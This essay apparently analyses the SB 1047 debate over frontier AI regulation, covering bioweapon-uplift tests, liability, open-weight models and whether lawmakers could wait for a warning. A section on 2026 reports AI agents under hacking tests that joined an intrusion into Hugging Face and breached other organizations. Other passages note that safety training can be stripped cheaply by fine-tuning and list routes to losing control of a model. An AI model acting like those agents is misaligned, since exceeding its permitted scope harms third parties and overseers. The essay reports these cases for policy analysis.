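False alarms are likely to become more common as models improve because of how developers test them. Karnofsky started from an ideal experiment that nobody could run, in which ordinary people try to make and release a real weapon with a model's help. A laboratory trial with harmless materials, like Active Site's, is the nearest practical substitute, but he warned that these trials are expensive and slow. Most evaluations in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of questions about biology or chemistry.

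Those simple tests can clear a weak model quickly and cheaply, but a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Cautious developers will still treat one as a warning. Karnofsky recommended a "buffer", meaning that safeguards should start when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is fairly near. A buffer makes it less likely that a dangerous model will go without safeguards, but more likely that a harmless one will trigger them.

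Skeptics who think that models will never learn much virology should be happy with an if-then rule, because the models would fail the easy tests and not trigger the safeguards. But many skeptics thought that models might learn the science and that attackers would still fail at the laboratory work. They should expect almost every capable model to pass the written tests and trigger the safeguards while remaining harmless, which would make the rule a substantial burden with little benefit.

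Something like this happened under the companies' own policies. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the biological safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent as a precaution, but still released both. If the models were in fact harmless, the false alarms led to extra security and some refused questions.

A laboratory trial could reduce false alarms, but it is too slow to inform decisions about whether a company may release a model. By the time Active Site's results appeared, the companies had moved on to newer models. Karnofsky describes a cheaper experiment whose result would not go out of date with the next model. Researchers could let one group of novices consult a human expert by text message, as a stand-in for some future AI, and leave a control group without one. If even the expert's advice did not help, the fear that chatbots could tutor novices would look badly mistaken. Some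 people were already running experiments of this kind in 2024, but could not share the details publicly.

Advocates also have to reconcile this reply with their argument that a null result does not show safety. If a null result from a weak study is not enough to reassure a legislator, it should not release a developer from its duties either. The two arguments are consistent only when a test is strong enough for a null result to be good evidence of safety. Simple tests are strong enough for models that plainly lack the necessary knowledge of biology, but nobody was worried about those models. For more capable models, an advocate who distrusts null results should want safeguards whatever the test results. The committee's decision to abolish the exemption is consistent with that view, but it largely removes the promised light treatment of harmless models.

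### Liability and open-weight models

Supporters argued that liability would not burden careful companies. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) listed four conditions that would all have to be met before a developer owed damages under the bill: someone suffered a catastrophic harm, a covered model caused or materially enabled it, public information or a weaker model could not have served just as well, and the developer failed to take reasonable care. A harmless model would never meet both of the first two conditions.

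The bill's final text supports their argument on penalties. Under its safety provisions, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty against a developer only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation ($10 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs) and 30 percent for later ones. For paperwork violations alone, a company faced a court order and possibly the state's legal fees.

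Russell and colleagues went too far when they argued that if liability made a company decide against releasing a model, the only explanation was that the company thought the risk was too high. A company may also fear a mistaken verdict, or the expense of winning a case. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similar models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could not know in advance exactly how much care was enough. The bill also voided contracts that shifted liability to customers.

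Open-weight models are the clearest example of how liability could stop a harmless release. Suppose, again with invented figures, that publishing a model's parameters would earn its developer $5 million and bring the public $100 million in benefits. If lawyers and insurance cost $6 million, the developer will keep the model to itself, even if everyone knows it is safe. A company that sells access to its model keeps more of the benefit and can more easily absorb the cost.

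The chamber had complained that developers would have to build "full shutdown" capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would make it harder to publish the parameters. The final bill gave open-weight developers some relief by requiring them to shut down only the copies they controlled. But the original developer remained responsible for modified versions unless someone else had spent more than $10 million, and at least 3 × 10^25 operations, on fine-tuning. The developer's tests therefore had to account for dangers that others might introduce later, which are much harder to rule out than dangers in the model as released.

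A false alarm also burdens an open-weight developer more. A company that keeps its model's parameters private can add filters, watch for misuse and still release the model. Karnofsky points out that anyone who has the parameters can remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. An open-weight developer may therefore have no safeguard except keeping the parameters private, so a false alarm could mean canceling the release.

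Russell and colleagues, many of whom worked with open-weight models every day, accepted that the bill might make companies think harder before publishing parameters. They did not think this was bad, since nobody can take back a model after its release. That is a strong argument for caution with dangerous models, but delaying or cancelling the release of a harmless one is a pure loss, and the third reply was supposed to show that such losses would be small.

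### Existing promises and the $100 million floor

The advocates' best evidence that compliance would be cheap was that the large developers had already promised to do much of what it would involve, and a law that requires a test adds no cost if the company was going to run the test anyway. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to test whether their models were close to those thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below them. By September 2024, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed if-then frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar in place by the next summit in 2025.

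For a company that keeps its promises to test, a legal duty to test has almost no benefit, because the company's own tests would have prevented the same harm. It also adds almost no cost, and most of what it adds comes from audits, signed statements and legal exposure. The duty matters most for a company that would otherwise break its promises or make none. Russell and colleagues thought this was a serious possibility, because companies were under great pressure to release models quickly and a careful company could lose ground to a careless one. METR had raised the same worry about voluntary policies a year earlier. A common legal duty removes part of that disadvantage, which helps even companies that already test their models.

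The other reply was that the bill would cost small companies nothing. Bengio and colleagues wrote that only the largest startups could afford to spend more than $100 million on training, the bill's threshold. They added that the bill created no licensing system, did not require companies to get permission and let them assess their own risks. The threshold answers the concern that the bill would directly burden startups with paperwork. But a startup that built its product on another developer's open-weight model could still lose out if that developer stopped releasing its weights.

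Opponents could reasonably worry that the legislature would lower the threshold later, once the reporting system existed. The bill's history partly supports this worry. The February text had no dollar threshold and covered any model expected to perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, so it would have covered cheaper models as training became more efficient. The final text covered fewer models but, without the exemption, imposed more requirements on the harmless ones.

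The state agency that could revise the computing thresholds from the start of 2027 could not change the dollar figures. Mowshowitz was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by then. If so, the agency could have narrowed the law by raising the computing threshold, but lowering it would not have covered any more models, because they would still have fallen below the $100 million minimum. The legislature would have had to vote again to include cheaper models.

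The standard of care could have risen without any vote, because courts would compare a developer's protocol with those of its rivals, and each company that adopted stricter safeguards would have made the others' safeguards look weaker. If the frontier companies had all treated their models as dangerous out of caution, a company with a harmless model might have paid for the same safeguards rather than risk having to justify their absence to a jury.

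## Whether lawmakers could have waited for a warning

People on both sides of the SB 1047 debate agreed that the models of 2024 were not dangerous. Dean Ball, who opposed the bill as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, said so outright. Nathan Calvin helped write the bill as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of its sponsors. In an August 2024 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said there was "pretty good evidence" that models of that size were not incredibly dangerous. He added that some people had worried about GPT-4 before its release, but it had not given bad actors much help.

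Ball thought legislators would have time to respond if a later model proved dangerous, but Calvin thought they probably would not. A legislator could accept that tests of GPT-4 revealed little about later models and still prefer to wait until one of those models failed a test.

### Three things to believe at once

Ball argued for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He said he would not necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon. He argued that a bill written after that could address risks that had proved real, instead of "stabbing in the dark". The evidence would probably also move the federal government to act, which he thought was better suited to the job than California. Passing SB 1047 without such evidence, he argued, would set a precedent for regulating new technologies on speculation. He also said AI progress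 might stall, as it had several times before.

Ball argued that a person who rejects waiting for a warning has to believe that models will leap from harmless to catastrophic, that the catastrophic ones will be out of control, and that governments will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found a sudden leap in harm easiest to believe for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that had just become useful to hackers might do great harm at once. A model that could help make a biological weapon at all could presumably help make a potent one, though Ball thought this risk was "at least a bit overrated" because of the practical work involved.

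He could see four ways to lose control of a dangerous model, any one of which would satisfy his second condition:

- The most advanced model might be open-weight from the start. Closed companies led the field, however, and somebody would have to spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and then choose to give it away.
- A closed company might control its model poorly. Ball replied that such companies can watch how people use their models, and that attempts to get around safeguards leave a pattern they can detect.
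- Open-weight developers might quickly match a dangerous closed model and publish theirs anyway. Ball doubted that Meta or the French company Mistral, with investors, employees and the world watching, would do this. He was impressed by the testing Meta had described for Llama 3.1.
- A malicious group might build its own model. Terrorists would struggle to find the resources, and China's government would have its own reasons to fear such a model. In any case, a hostile state would not care about a lawsuit from California's Attorney General.

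Ball found the belief in government indifference the least plausible. During the pandemic, the federal government had taken sweeping control of the economy within weeks. It could use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to seize the leading companies' computers. California's legislature had also taken SB 1047 a long way without any evidence of danger. Ball concluded that the beliefs were unlikely to all be true, though this was not "literally impossible".

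### Whether all three have to hold

Waiting fails if a dangerous model gets out of control before an effective rule is in force. Let N be the notice that legislators get, from the first warning they would act on to the loss of control, and let L be the time they need to put a rule into effect. Waiting fails whenever

L > N.

A sudden leap in AI capabilities would give legislators less notice, and indifference would make them slower to pass a law, but a law can be late without either. If models improve gradually and legislators get ten months' notice, start work that day and take fifteen months, their law is still five months late. So Ball's opponents did not need to assume the leap or the indifference that he asked them to believe in.

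Gradual improvement can even make it harder to wait for a warning, because no single model triggers one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. A legislator who compares each new model only with the previous one may never see a reason to act.

Loss of control, by contrast, does have to happen for a late law to do harm. But Ball dismissed the four routes one at a time, and their chances add up. If each had a hypothetical, independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 34 percent.

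The three main conditions also affect one another. If each had a 30 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 3 percent. But a sudden leap would give developers less time to build safeguards and officials less time to understand the problem. If the leap raised the chance of poor control to 50 percent, and the two together raised the chance of a slow response to 60 percent, the combined chance would be 9 percent. A frightening leap could also make a slow response less likely, as in Ball's pandemic example. If it cut that chance to 10 percent, with the chance of poor control still at 50 percent, the combined chance would be 1.5 percent.

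As Ball's fourth route shows, a danger counts against waiting only if an early law would have prevented it. His critics tended to miss this, though Calvin conceded a version of it. He said that if someone could make a very dangerous model for $10,000, it would get out regardless of California's liability law. An early state law could help only with expensive models built by companies that wanted to do business in the state.

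### Which warning to wait for

Ball's essay was about waiting until tests or other evidence showed that models *could* cause a catastrophe. He seemed to ask for more when he debated Calvin on The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Emergency Pod*, while the bill was still before the legislature. He said that there had been no AI Chernobyl, and that if the country was going to outlaw AI progress, he would rather it did so after "at least 1 concrete example of a major problem".

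Waiting for a worrying test result is a reasonable policy if the tests are good, but waiting for an accident is much riskier when the accident might be a pandemic. In support of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had quoted the Center for a New American Security's warning that regulation would come too late if lawmakers waited for "concrete harms". That warning is not an objection to waiting for a test result.

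Ball believed regulators had effectively outlawed nuclear power after a few major accidents. This was an awkward comparison for him, because it suggests that people who dislike heavy regulation should worry about what follows a disaster. Calvin argued this in his interview, predicting that rules written after a catastrophe would be "a lot less nuanced and deferential" than SB 1047. Ball could answer that a mild law would not prevent a harsh one later, and that a new regulator might do damage in the meantime. But neither man expected legislators to write their best law just after a disaster.

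### What the advocates thought waiting would cost

The advocates' strongest argument concerned open-weight models. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* said, "Once a model is released open-weight, it can never be taken back." A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix a safeguard for every user at once or switch the model off, but it can do neither after publishing the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep it or post it elsewhere.

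Safeguards offer little protection once a model's parameters are public. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one group of researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing, and another did similar damage with about a hundred examples. Researchers have also stripped protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but the developer can withdraw that service. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing dangerous material before training was ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defenses added afterward, though it may also deprive the model of some useful knowledge.

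Because an open-weight release cannot be reversed, a single mistake can do lasting harm, which makes acting late more dangerous. But irreversibility does not show that any particular release is a mistake. The federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a middle position in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as they improved. Waiting while monitoring works only if the government can act faster than developers publish models.

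Calvin did not think legislators could act that fast. "If you wait until it is incredibly clear," he said of AI, "you're just going to be too late." SB 1047 had needed most of a year to get through the legislature, it would need more time to take effect, and it might fail and have to start again. He cited a bill that Wiener had introduced at least three times to remove the requirement that prosecutors in car break-in cases prove the owner had locked the door. Even this small change took years.

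His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, wondered whether advocates might be using up their political support on a bill that would look wrong in six to twelve months. Calvin thought political support grew with use, like a muscle, though he admitted that the bill's opponents had been building theirs too. He also thought the text would age well because it asked for reasonable care and good cybersecurity instead of listing particular precautions. People familiar with the work had told him that compliance might cost a single-digit percentage of what a model cost to train, or $1 million to $9 million for a $100 million model.

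A warning may also come too late, because a new model's abilities are hard to predict. But the same uncertainty makes an early law more likely to target the wrong thing, which was Ball's point about stabbing in the dark.

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gave this problem its current name, the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, or make protection impossible if AI abilities jump. Ninety-six experts contributed to the report, which recommends no policies but mentions partial remedies, including early-warning systems and rules that take effect when evidence of a risk appears. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeated the passage a few months later.

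Ball was worried about the first danger and Calvin about the second, and which is worse depends on the harm in question. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but say that waiting for conclusive evidence is "not a viable option for severe harms". They still put off work on some risks until they knew more, because they expected to see those risks coming in time. But they were planning their own research, which a company can change much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

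Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, were more suspicious of calls to wait. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also demanded more evidence, which helped to delay regulation. Two of the three had signed the academics' letter. Their examples show that an industry can use such demands to stall, but not that Ball was stalling. The two January studies had also looked for the danger and found no significant effect. Their proposal is more useful than the comparison. They argue that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for doing so. Such a law would suit a legislator who agrees with Ball that the evidence is thin but doubts that it will emerge on its own.

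### From warning to law

Legislators did eventually act, and the dates of two laws show how long they took. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

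The answer depends on which of the developers' biological warnings starts the clock. The table gives the interval in months, to the nearest month.

| Warning | SB 53 signed | SB 53 in force | RAISE Act signed | RAISE Act in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates o1 a medium risk (September 2024) | 13 | 16 | 15 | 28 |
| Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs stricter protections (May 2025) | 4 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
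| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High (July 2025) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 18 |

This seems at first to support Ball. The warnings came in stages over two years, and a California law took effect seven months after Anthropic's announcement, near the short end of Ball's range of 6 to 18 months. SB 1047 had gone from introduction to final passage in less than seven months.

But California had begun working on frontier AI legislation before May 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recounts in its analysis of SB 53 that Newsom set up a working group on frontier models after he vetoed SB 1047, and that the new bill was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto and almost 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. The earlier bill, which Ball had called premature, therefore did much to shorten the intervals in the table,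 and this is what Calvin meant by a muscle.

The law that passed, SB 53, was also weaker. It relies mainly on disclosure, while SB 1047 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If the models of 2025 had been as dangerous as Anthropic feared they might be, requiring companies to publish safety plans would have provided only modest protection.

It is also unclear which warning Ball would have accepted. The developers' warnings in 2025 were precautionary, and firmer ones came only in 2026. A legislature that waited for Anthropic's September 2026 finding, and then took the 15 months California needed after the veto, would have had a law in December 2027.

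### How far behind the open-weight models were

Whether December 2027 would be too late depends partly on how soon open-weight developers catch up, and published estimates vary. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from November of that year, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones and said the gap had shortened. Bengio and colleagues also wrote "less than one year" in February 2026, though their chart's caption puts the gap at about a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at about four months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives "only several months", citing research from 2025.

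If open-weight models lag by four months, one as capable overall as Anthropic's model of September 2026 would appear around January 2027. If they lag by a year, it would appear in September 2027. Both dates fall before December 2027, so legislators who had waited for a firm finding would probably have been too late. For the weaker warning of May 2025, the length of the lag matters more. With a four-month lag, a comparable open-weight model would appear in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53 but before it took effect. With a one-year lag, it would appear in May 2026, when the law had been in force for four months.

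One case fits the shorter estimate. Four months after OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that Bengio and colleagues describe as comparable to o1 on several benchmarks.

But these estimates measure general ability, and a model can match another in mathematics without matching it in virology, especially if its developer has removed dangerous biology from the training data. Catching up also does not prove that anyone has published a catastrophic model. In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019. Bengio and colleagues note that before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned versions for harmful use and reported that they stayed below its high-capability threshold. Ball had expected this kind of caution from well-known companies, though OpenAI's result is self-reported.

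Ball was right that the leading models would start out closed, but less accurate about who would follow. He discussed Meta and Mistral, but Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, became particularly important publishers of open-weight models. Passing a California law earlier would have had limited influence over them. The short gap is therefore a good argument against waiting but a weaker one for SB 1047, which might not have stopped the release that mattered.

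### The agent incidents of 2026

Ball's second route, a closed company that controls its model poorly, looked unlikely in 2024. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's parameters, though they doubted that data centers could withstand the most capable attackers. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests.

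These computer intrusions were close to the "concrete example" Ball had asked for, so they test his prediction that governments would respond forcefully once AI frightened them. They provide no evidence that a model can help anyone make a pathogen, and they don't bear on what RAND and OpenAI measured in 2024.

So far the result is mixed. On September 29, eleven weeks after the attack, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but the accord is voluntary. Binding federal rules may yet follow, since eleven weeks is well short of Ball's 6 to 18 months. An intrusion that killed nobody is also a weak test of how a government would react to a biological threat. California already had binding rules in force that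 summer under SB 53, which legislators had passed the year before without waiting for an incident.

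## How legislators, officials and the governor judged the replies

Most officials who judged SB 1047 in writing agreed that a law should look ahead to future models. They disagreed about whether it would be cheap to comply with, and few discussed the studies that found no uplift. It is hard to tell what persuaded them, because a legislator may follow a party, a donor or a trusted colleague, and a governor chooses which reasons to put in a veto message. Their written reasons and the clauses they added or removed are better evidence than their votes, although companies were lobbying over the same clauses.

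### What the Assembly committee adopted

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the fullest written verdict in its June 2024 analysis, which cited neither of the January studies. Its analysts opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of dangers including human extinction, then quoted two open letters from 2023. One asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The other, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such letters show that well-informed people were worried, but they don't measure the risk. The analysts had some excuse, since they were concentrating on amendments and trying not to repeat what the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) had covered in April.

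They agreed with the skeptics that GPT-4 was probably harmless but backed the bill anyway. This was the advocates' first reply, and the committee took it further than most of them had. It accepted that even models above the bill's threshold might prove "completely harmless", so it gave the proposed Frontier Model Division the power to change the computing thresholds from 2027. The division would have had to consider how much computation had gone into models since identified as likely to cause harm. A skeptic could still object to starting with a guessed threshold, but the division could have used evidence to correct it.

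The committee was less friendly to the idea of marginal risk. The bill that reached it counted a harm only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", which in effect applied the skeptics' standard to every kind of harm. The analysts worried that this would exclude a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. They narrowed the exclusion to harms that came from publicly accessible information. The bill was written with agents in mind, and after this change it might have covered an agent that ran the software or placed the orders itself, since such help goes beyond information.

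They called this solution imperfect, partly because an advanced AI might have written some of the information online. If so, each model that put dangerous instructions on the internet would make the next model's instructions look less harmful by comparison.

Only half of the second reply appears in the committee's reasoning. The analysts did not treat GPT-4's apparent harmlessness as evidence that its successors would be harmless. But they did not discuss sample sizes or statistical power, or explain how they had reached their view of GPT-4. The committee could have made the same argument if RAND and OpenAI had run trials ten times as large and found no uplift.

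The analysts also called the bill's requirements "not onerous", which is the third reply's conclusion. They first noted that the duties applied only to models with more than $100 million in computing costs, but this doesn't show how much those models' developers would have to pay to comply. They also pointed out that the risk assessments resembled national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers already claimed to follow. This is a decent argument about testing, but it does not cover the outside audits that the same amendments made compulsory from 2028. Finally, developers would need to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which answered a complaint from people who work with open-weight models.

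The committee struck out the exemption for harmless models. It regarded the duties as "the bare minimum" for any model above a certain size, whatever the tests found. That position is respectable, but it was less favorable to a skeptic who expected every model to be harmless.

### The hearing of June 18

Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, used the first reply at the committee's hearing on the bill. He told members that the bill dealt with risks "that current models do not pose but the next generation may", including another global pandemic, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

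Think tanks had emphasized the January studies, but neither of the two opposing witnesses argued in their opening testimony that researchers had looked for bioweapons uplift and not found it. One, from a San Diego weather-forecasting company, conceded that the bill would not cover the company's model but feared that rules for the largest models would eventually hurt the small companies that build on them. The other, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the thresholds, the shutdown requirement and developers' liability for what other people did with their models.

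Jacqui Irwin, a member of the committee, came closest to raising the issue. She told Wiener that many people thought the bill premature "before the risks are known", and asked him what harm there was in waiting. He cited data privacy and social media, where legislators had waited until the damage was done. The comparison explains why he distrusted industry's requests for patience. It is a weak answer about biological weapons, because acting late does much less good after a pandemic than after companies have misused people's data. He did not mention the risk that developers would publish dangerous model parameters that nobody could withdraw, which would have been a better reason to act quickly.

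Irwin then asked how long the tests would take, and Wiener called on Chris Painter, policy director of METR, which took no position on the bill. Painter's impression was that finding early evidence that a dangerous capability was absent took fewer than ten weeks for the models of the day. He put the cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, which would be a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run.

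Painter's account is the best support the third reply received in the legislature, because he worked on such tests and had no stake in the vote. But he was describing how long it took to clear models that plainly lacked the capability. A more capable model would take longer, and his figures did not include protocols, audits and signed statements.

Wiener told Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, that "the fundamental objection really boils down to the liability piece". He had an interest in believing this, because it meant that nobody had refuted his case for the danger, but Daylami's testimony supports him. So does Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, which described whether to blame the AI or its user as the question running through the whole debate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said that as far as she knew, the definition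 of critical harm had not been at issue.

When Wiener reassured the committee, he made the liability sound narrower than it was. He said only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had failed to do the safety evaluation and a catastrophe followed. According to the committee's own summary, the bill also allowed court action when there was an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that had done a careless evaluation could not have counted on avoiding liability either. Wiener was more accurate about what he had refused to include, which was a licensing system, a right for private citizens to sue, and strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it has acted reasonably.

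### The roll calls

The Senate passed the bill 32–1, according to the committee's analysis. The Assembly's vote on August 28 was 48–16, according to the official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), though press accounts differed on the total. Thirteen other members who had answered the roll that morning did not vote.

Opposition had clearly grown, but the two houses did not vote on the same bill. The version the Senate passed still exempted harmless models. By August that exemption was gone, and Waters (2024) reported in *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* that the Assembly's appropriations committee had made further significant changes. Some of the summer's amendments made the bill stricter and others milder. Companies also had three more months to lobby before the Assembly voted. At the June hearing, Wiener said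 the "heavy feedback" had begun about two months earlier, which left opponents little time before the Senate's vote in May.

Party explains part of the result. Nine of the 16 opponents were Republicans and seven were Democrats. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill.

Most of the members who opposed SB 1047 were willing to regulate AI in other ways. On the same day, the Assembly voted 73 to 0 for SB 942, which required companies to offer tools for detecting AI-generated content, and 14 of SB 1047's 16 opponents were among those in favor. They may have preferred to address a harm that people could already see, or they may have thought detection tools were a smaller burden. The journal prints no speeches that would show which reason mattered.

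In committee, Patterson told Wiener, "I don't think what you're trying to accomplish is crazy," and said that something needed to happen. He complained that he had not had time to hear from the companies about the latest amendments. Josh Hoover spoke of "inherent risks" and asked the opponents what a better balance would look like. Irwin asked about waiting, but also whether the state could hire enough experts and what would be lost if development slowed. All three voted against the bill. At least two of them accepted that there was some danger but still would not support the bill's duties.

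### Objections from Washington

Zoe Lofgren rejected the advocates' starting point more clearly than any other official. In the passage of her letter that Wiener quoted in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, she criticized the bill for "addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring demonstrable harms such as misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes.

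Wiener's answer on priorities was good. California's legislators consider AI bills one at a time, so SB 1047 did not prevent the state from acting on deepfakes. He named nine other bills that dealt with the problems on her list or with related ones. About 30 of the session's AI bills were still pending, and a number of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those.

Wiener was less convincing about the word "existential". He wrote that such threats were "not the focus of this legislation", which addressed tangible dangers to national security and public safety. But Lofgren had not invented this description, since in June the Assembly committee had twice quoted the phrase "human extinction" when summarizing the bill's purpose. Wiener's narrower version was easier to defend and closer to the bill's text, but legislators who read the committee's analysis had received the broader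 one.

Lofgren's sharper complaint was that the bill relied on standards that "do not yet exist". Wiener pointed to promises companies had made in Seoul and to draft guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. If legislators insisted on waiting for completely clear standards, he wrote, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all."

That is true of many laws, and courts apply vague standards such as reasonable care every day. But the problem remains for a rule that depends on tests. OpenAI had admitted in January that nobody knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous, and draft guidance could not answer that question. Lofgren's objection therefore weakened the third reply more than the first, because legislators can cover future models without any agreed test but need a way to identify harmless models before they can promise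 to exempt them.

The federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a position between the two sides in July 2024, when it chose to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. Its decision to monitor them suggests that it did not take the null results as proof of safety. Like the safety advocates, the agency wanted more evidence and thought later models might change the answer.

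The agency did not accept the advocates' remedy, which was to put legal duties in place before a dangerous model appeared. It wanted to see the evidence before restricting models. Both sides of the debate over California's SB 1047 could cite this position. The bill did not restrict open-weight models as a class, so a supporter could describe its testing duties as a way to get the information the agency wanted. An opponent could reply that the bill's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was a restriction, and that the federal government had just declined to impose one.

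### What the governor asked for

Newsom's veto message of September 29, 2024, also offered some support to each side. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted its central passage the following July. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and he wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action." Someone who wanted legislators to wait until a model failed a serious test could have agreed with that sentence, because a failed test could provide a warning before a catastrophe.

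Newsom then declined to accept a solution that was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". By asking for a trajectory, he agreed with the advocates that tests of one generation of models, such as the null result for GPT-4, could not settle the matter. He was also right that the advocates had not measured the trend themselves.

But applied strictly, this demand would have delayed any law for years. Two years after the veto, researchers still had only one substantial laboratory trial of novices, which is not enough to show a trend.

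Newsom's other objections were to the bill's scope. He faulted it for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, more specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener complained that the governor had accused the bill of both not going far enough and going too far.

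Both accusations can be true of a poor proxy. The Assembly committee had conceded in June that the computing threshold might err in either direction, and had made the threshold adjustable for that reason. Newsom responded to the same problem by rejecting the bill.

The complaint about high-risk settings applies less well to biological weapons. It makes sense for software that screens job applicants or helps run a hospital, because the danger depends on where someone installs it. The chatbots in the January studies were general-purpose products, and the fear was that anyone could use one at home. A law that covered only AI in sensitive settings could miss that danger completely.

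The California Chamber of Commerce had made nearly the same complaint in June, when it wrote that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The resemblance is consistent with successful lobbying but is weak evidence of it, since many people who think about AI regulation hold this view without prompting from the chamber. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry", though she had reason to prefer that explanation to a failure of her own argument.

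Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", saying that some of the leading minds in AI had helped to craft it. His office also cited a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Newsom had the stronger argument here, because expert opinion is a kind of evidence but not an analysis of a trend. Wiener made a fair point about timing when he said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. Since they arrived with the veto, stronger evidence might not have helped much.

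### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened experts to produce the analysis he had asked for. They were led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In their final report of June 17, 2025, the three leaders endorsed no particular bill. But they wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "for novices" had grown since their March draft. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted that passage. The leaders also pointed to jumps in capability that the leading companies had reported in their own models.

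The advocates could fairly claim this as a success for the first reply, since the governor's own experts had examined the trend and found it worrying. But the evidence was weaker than the experts' wording suggests. Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4, which came between the draft and the final report, was only precautionary, and the Active Site trial that summer found no significant benefit to novices. The experts had good grounds for writing that models knew more than before, but less support for what they wrote about what novices could do with them.

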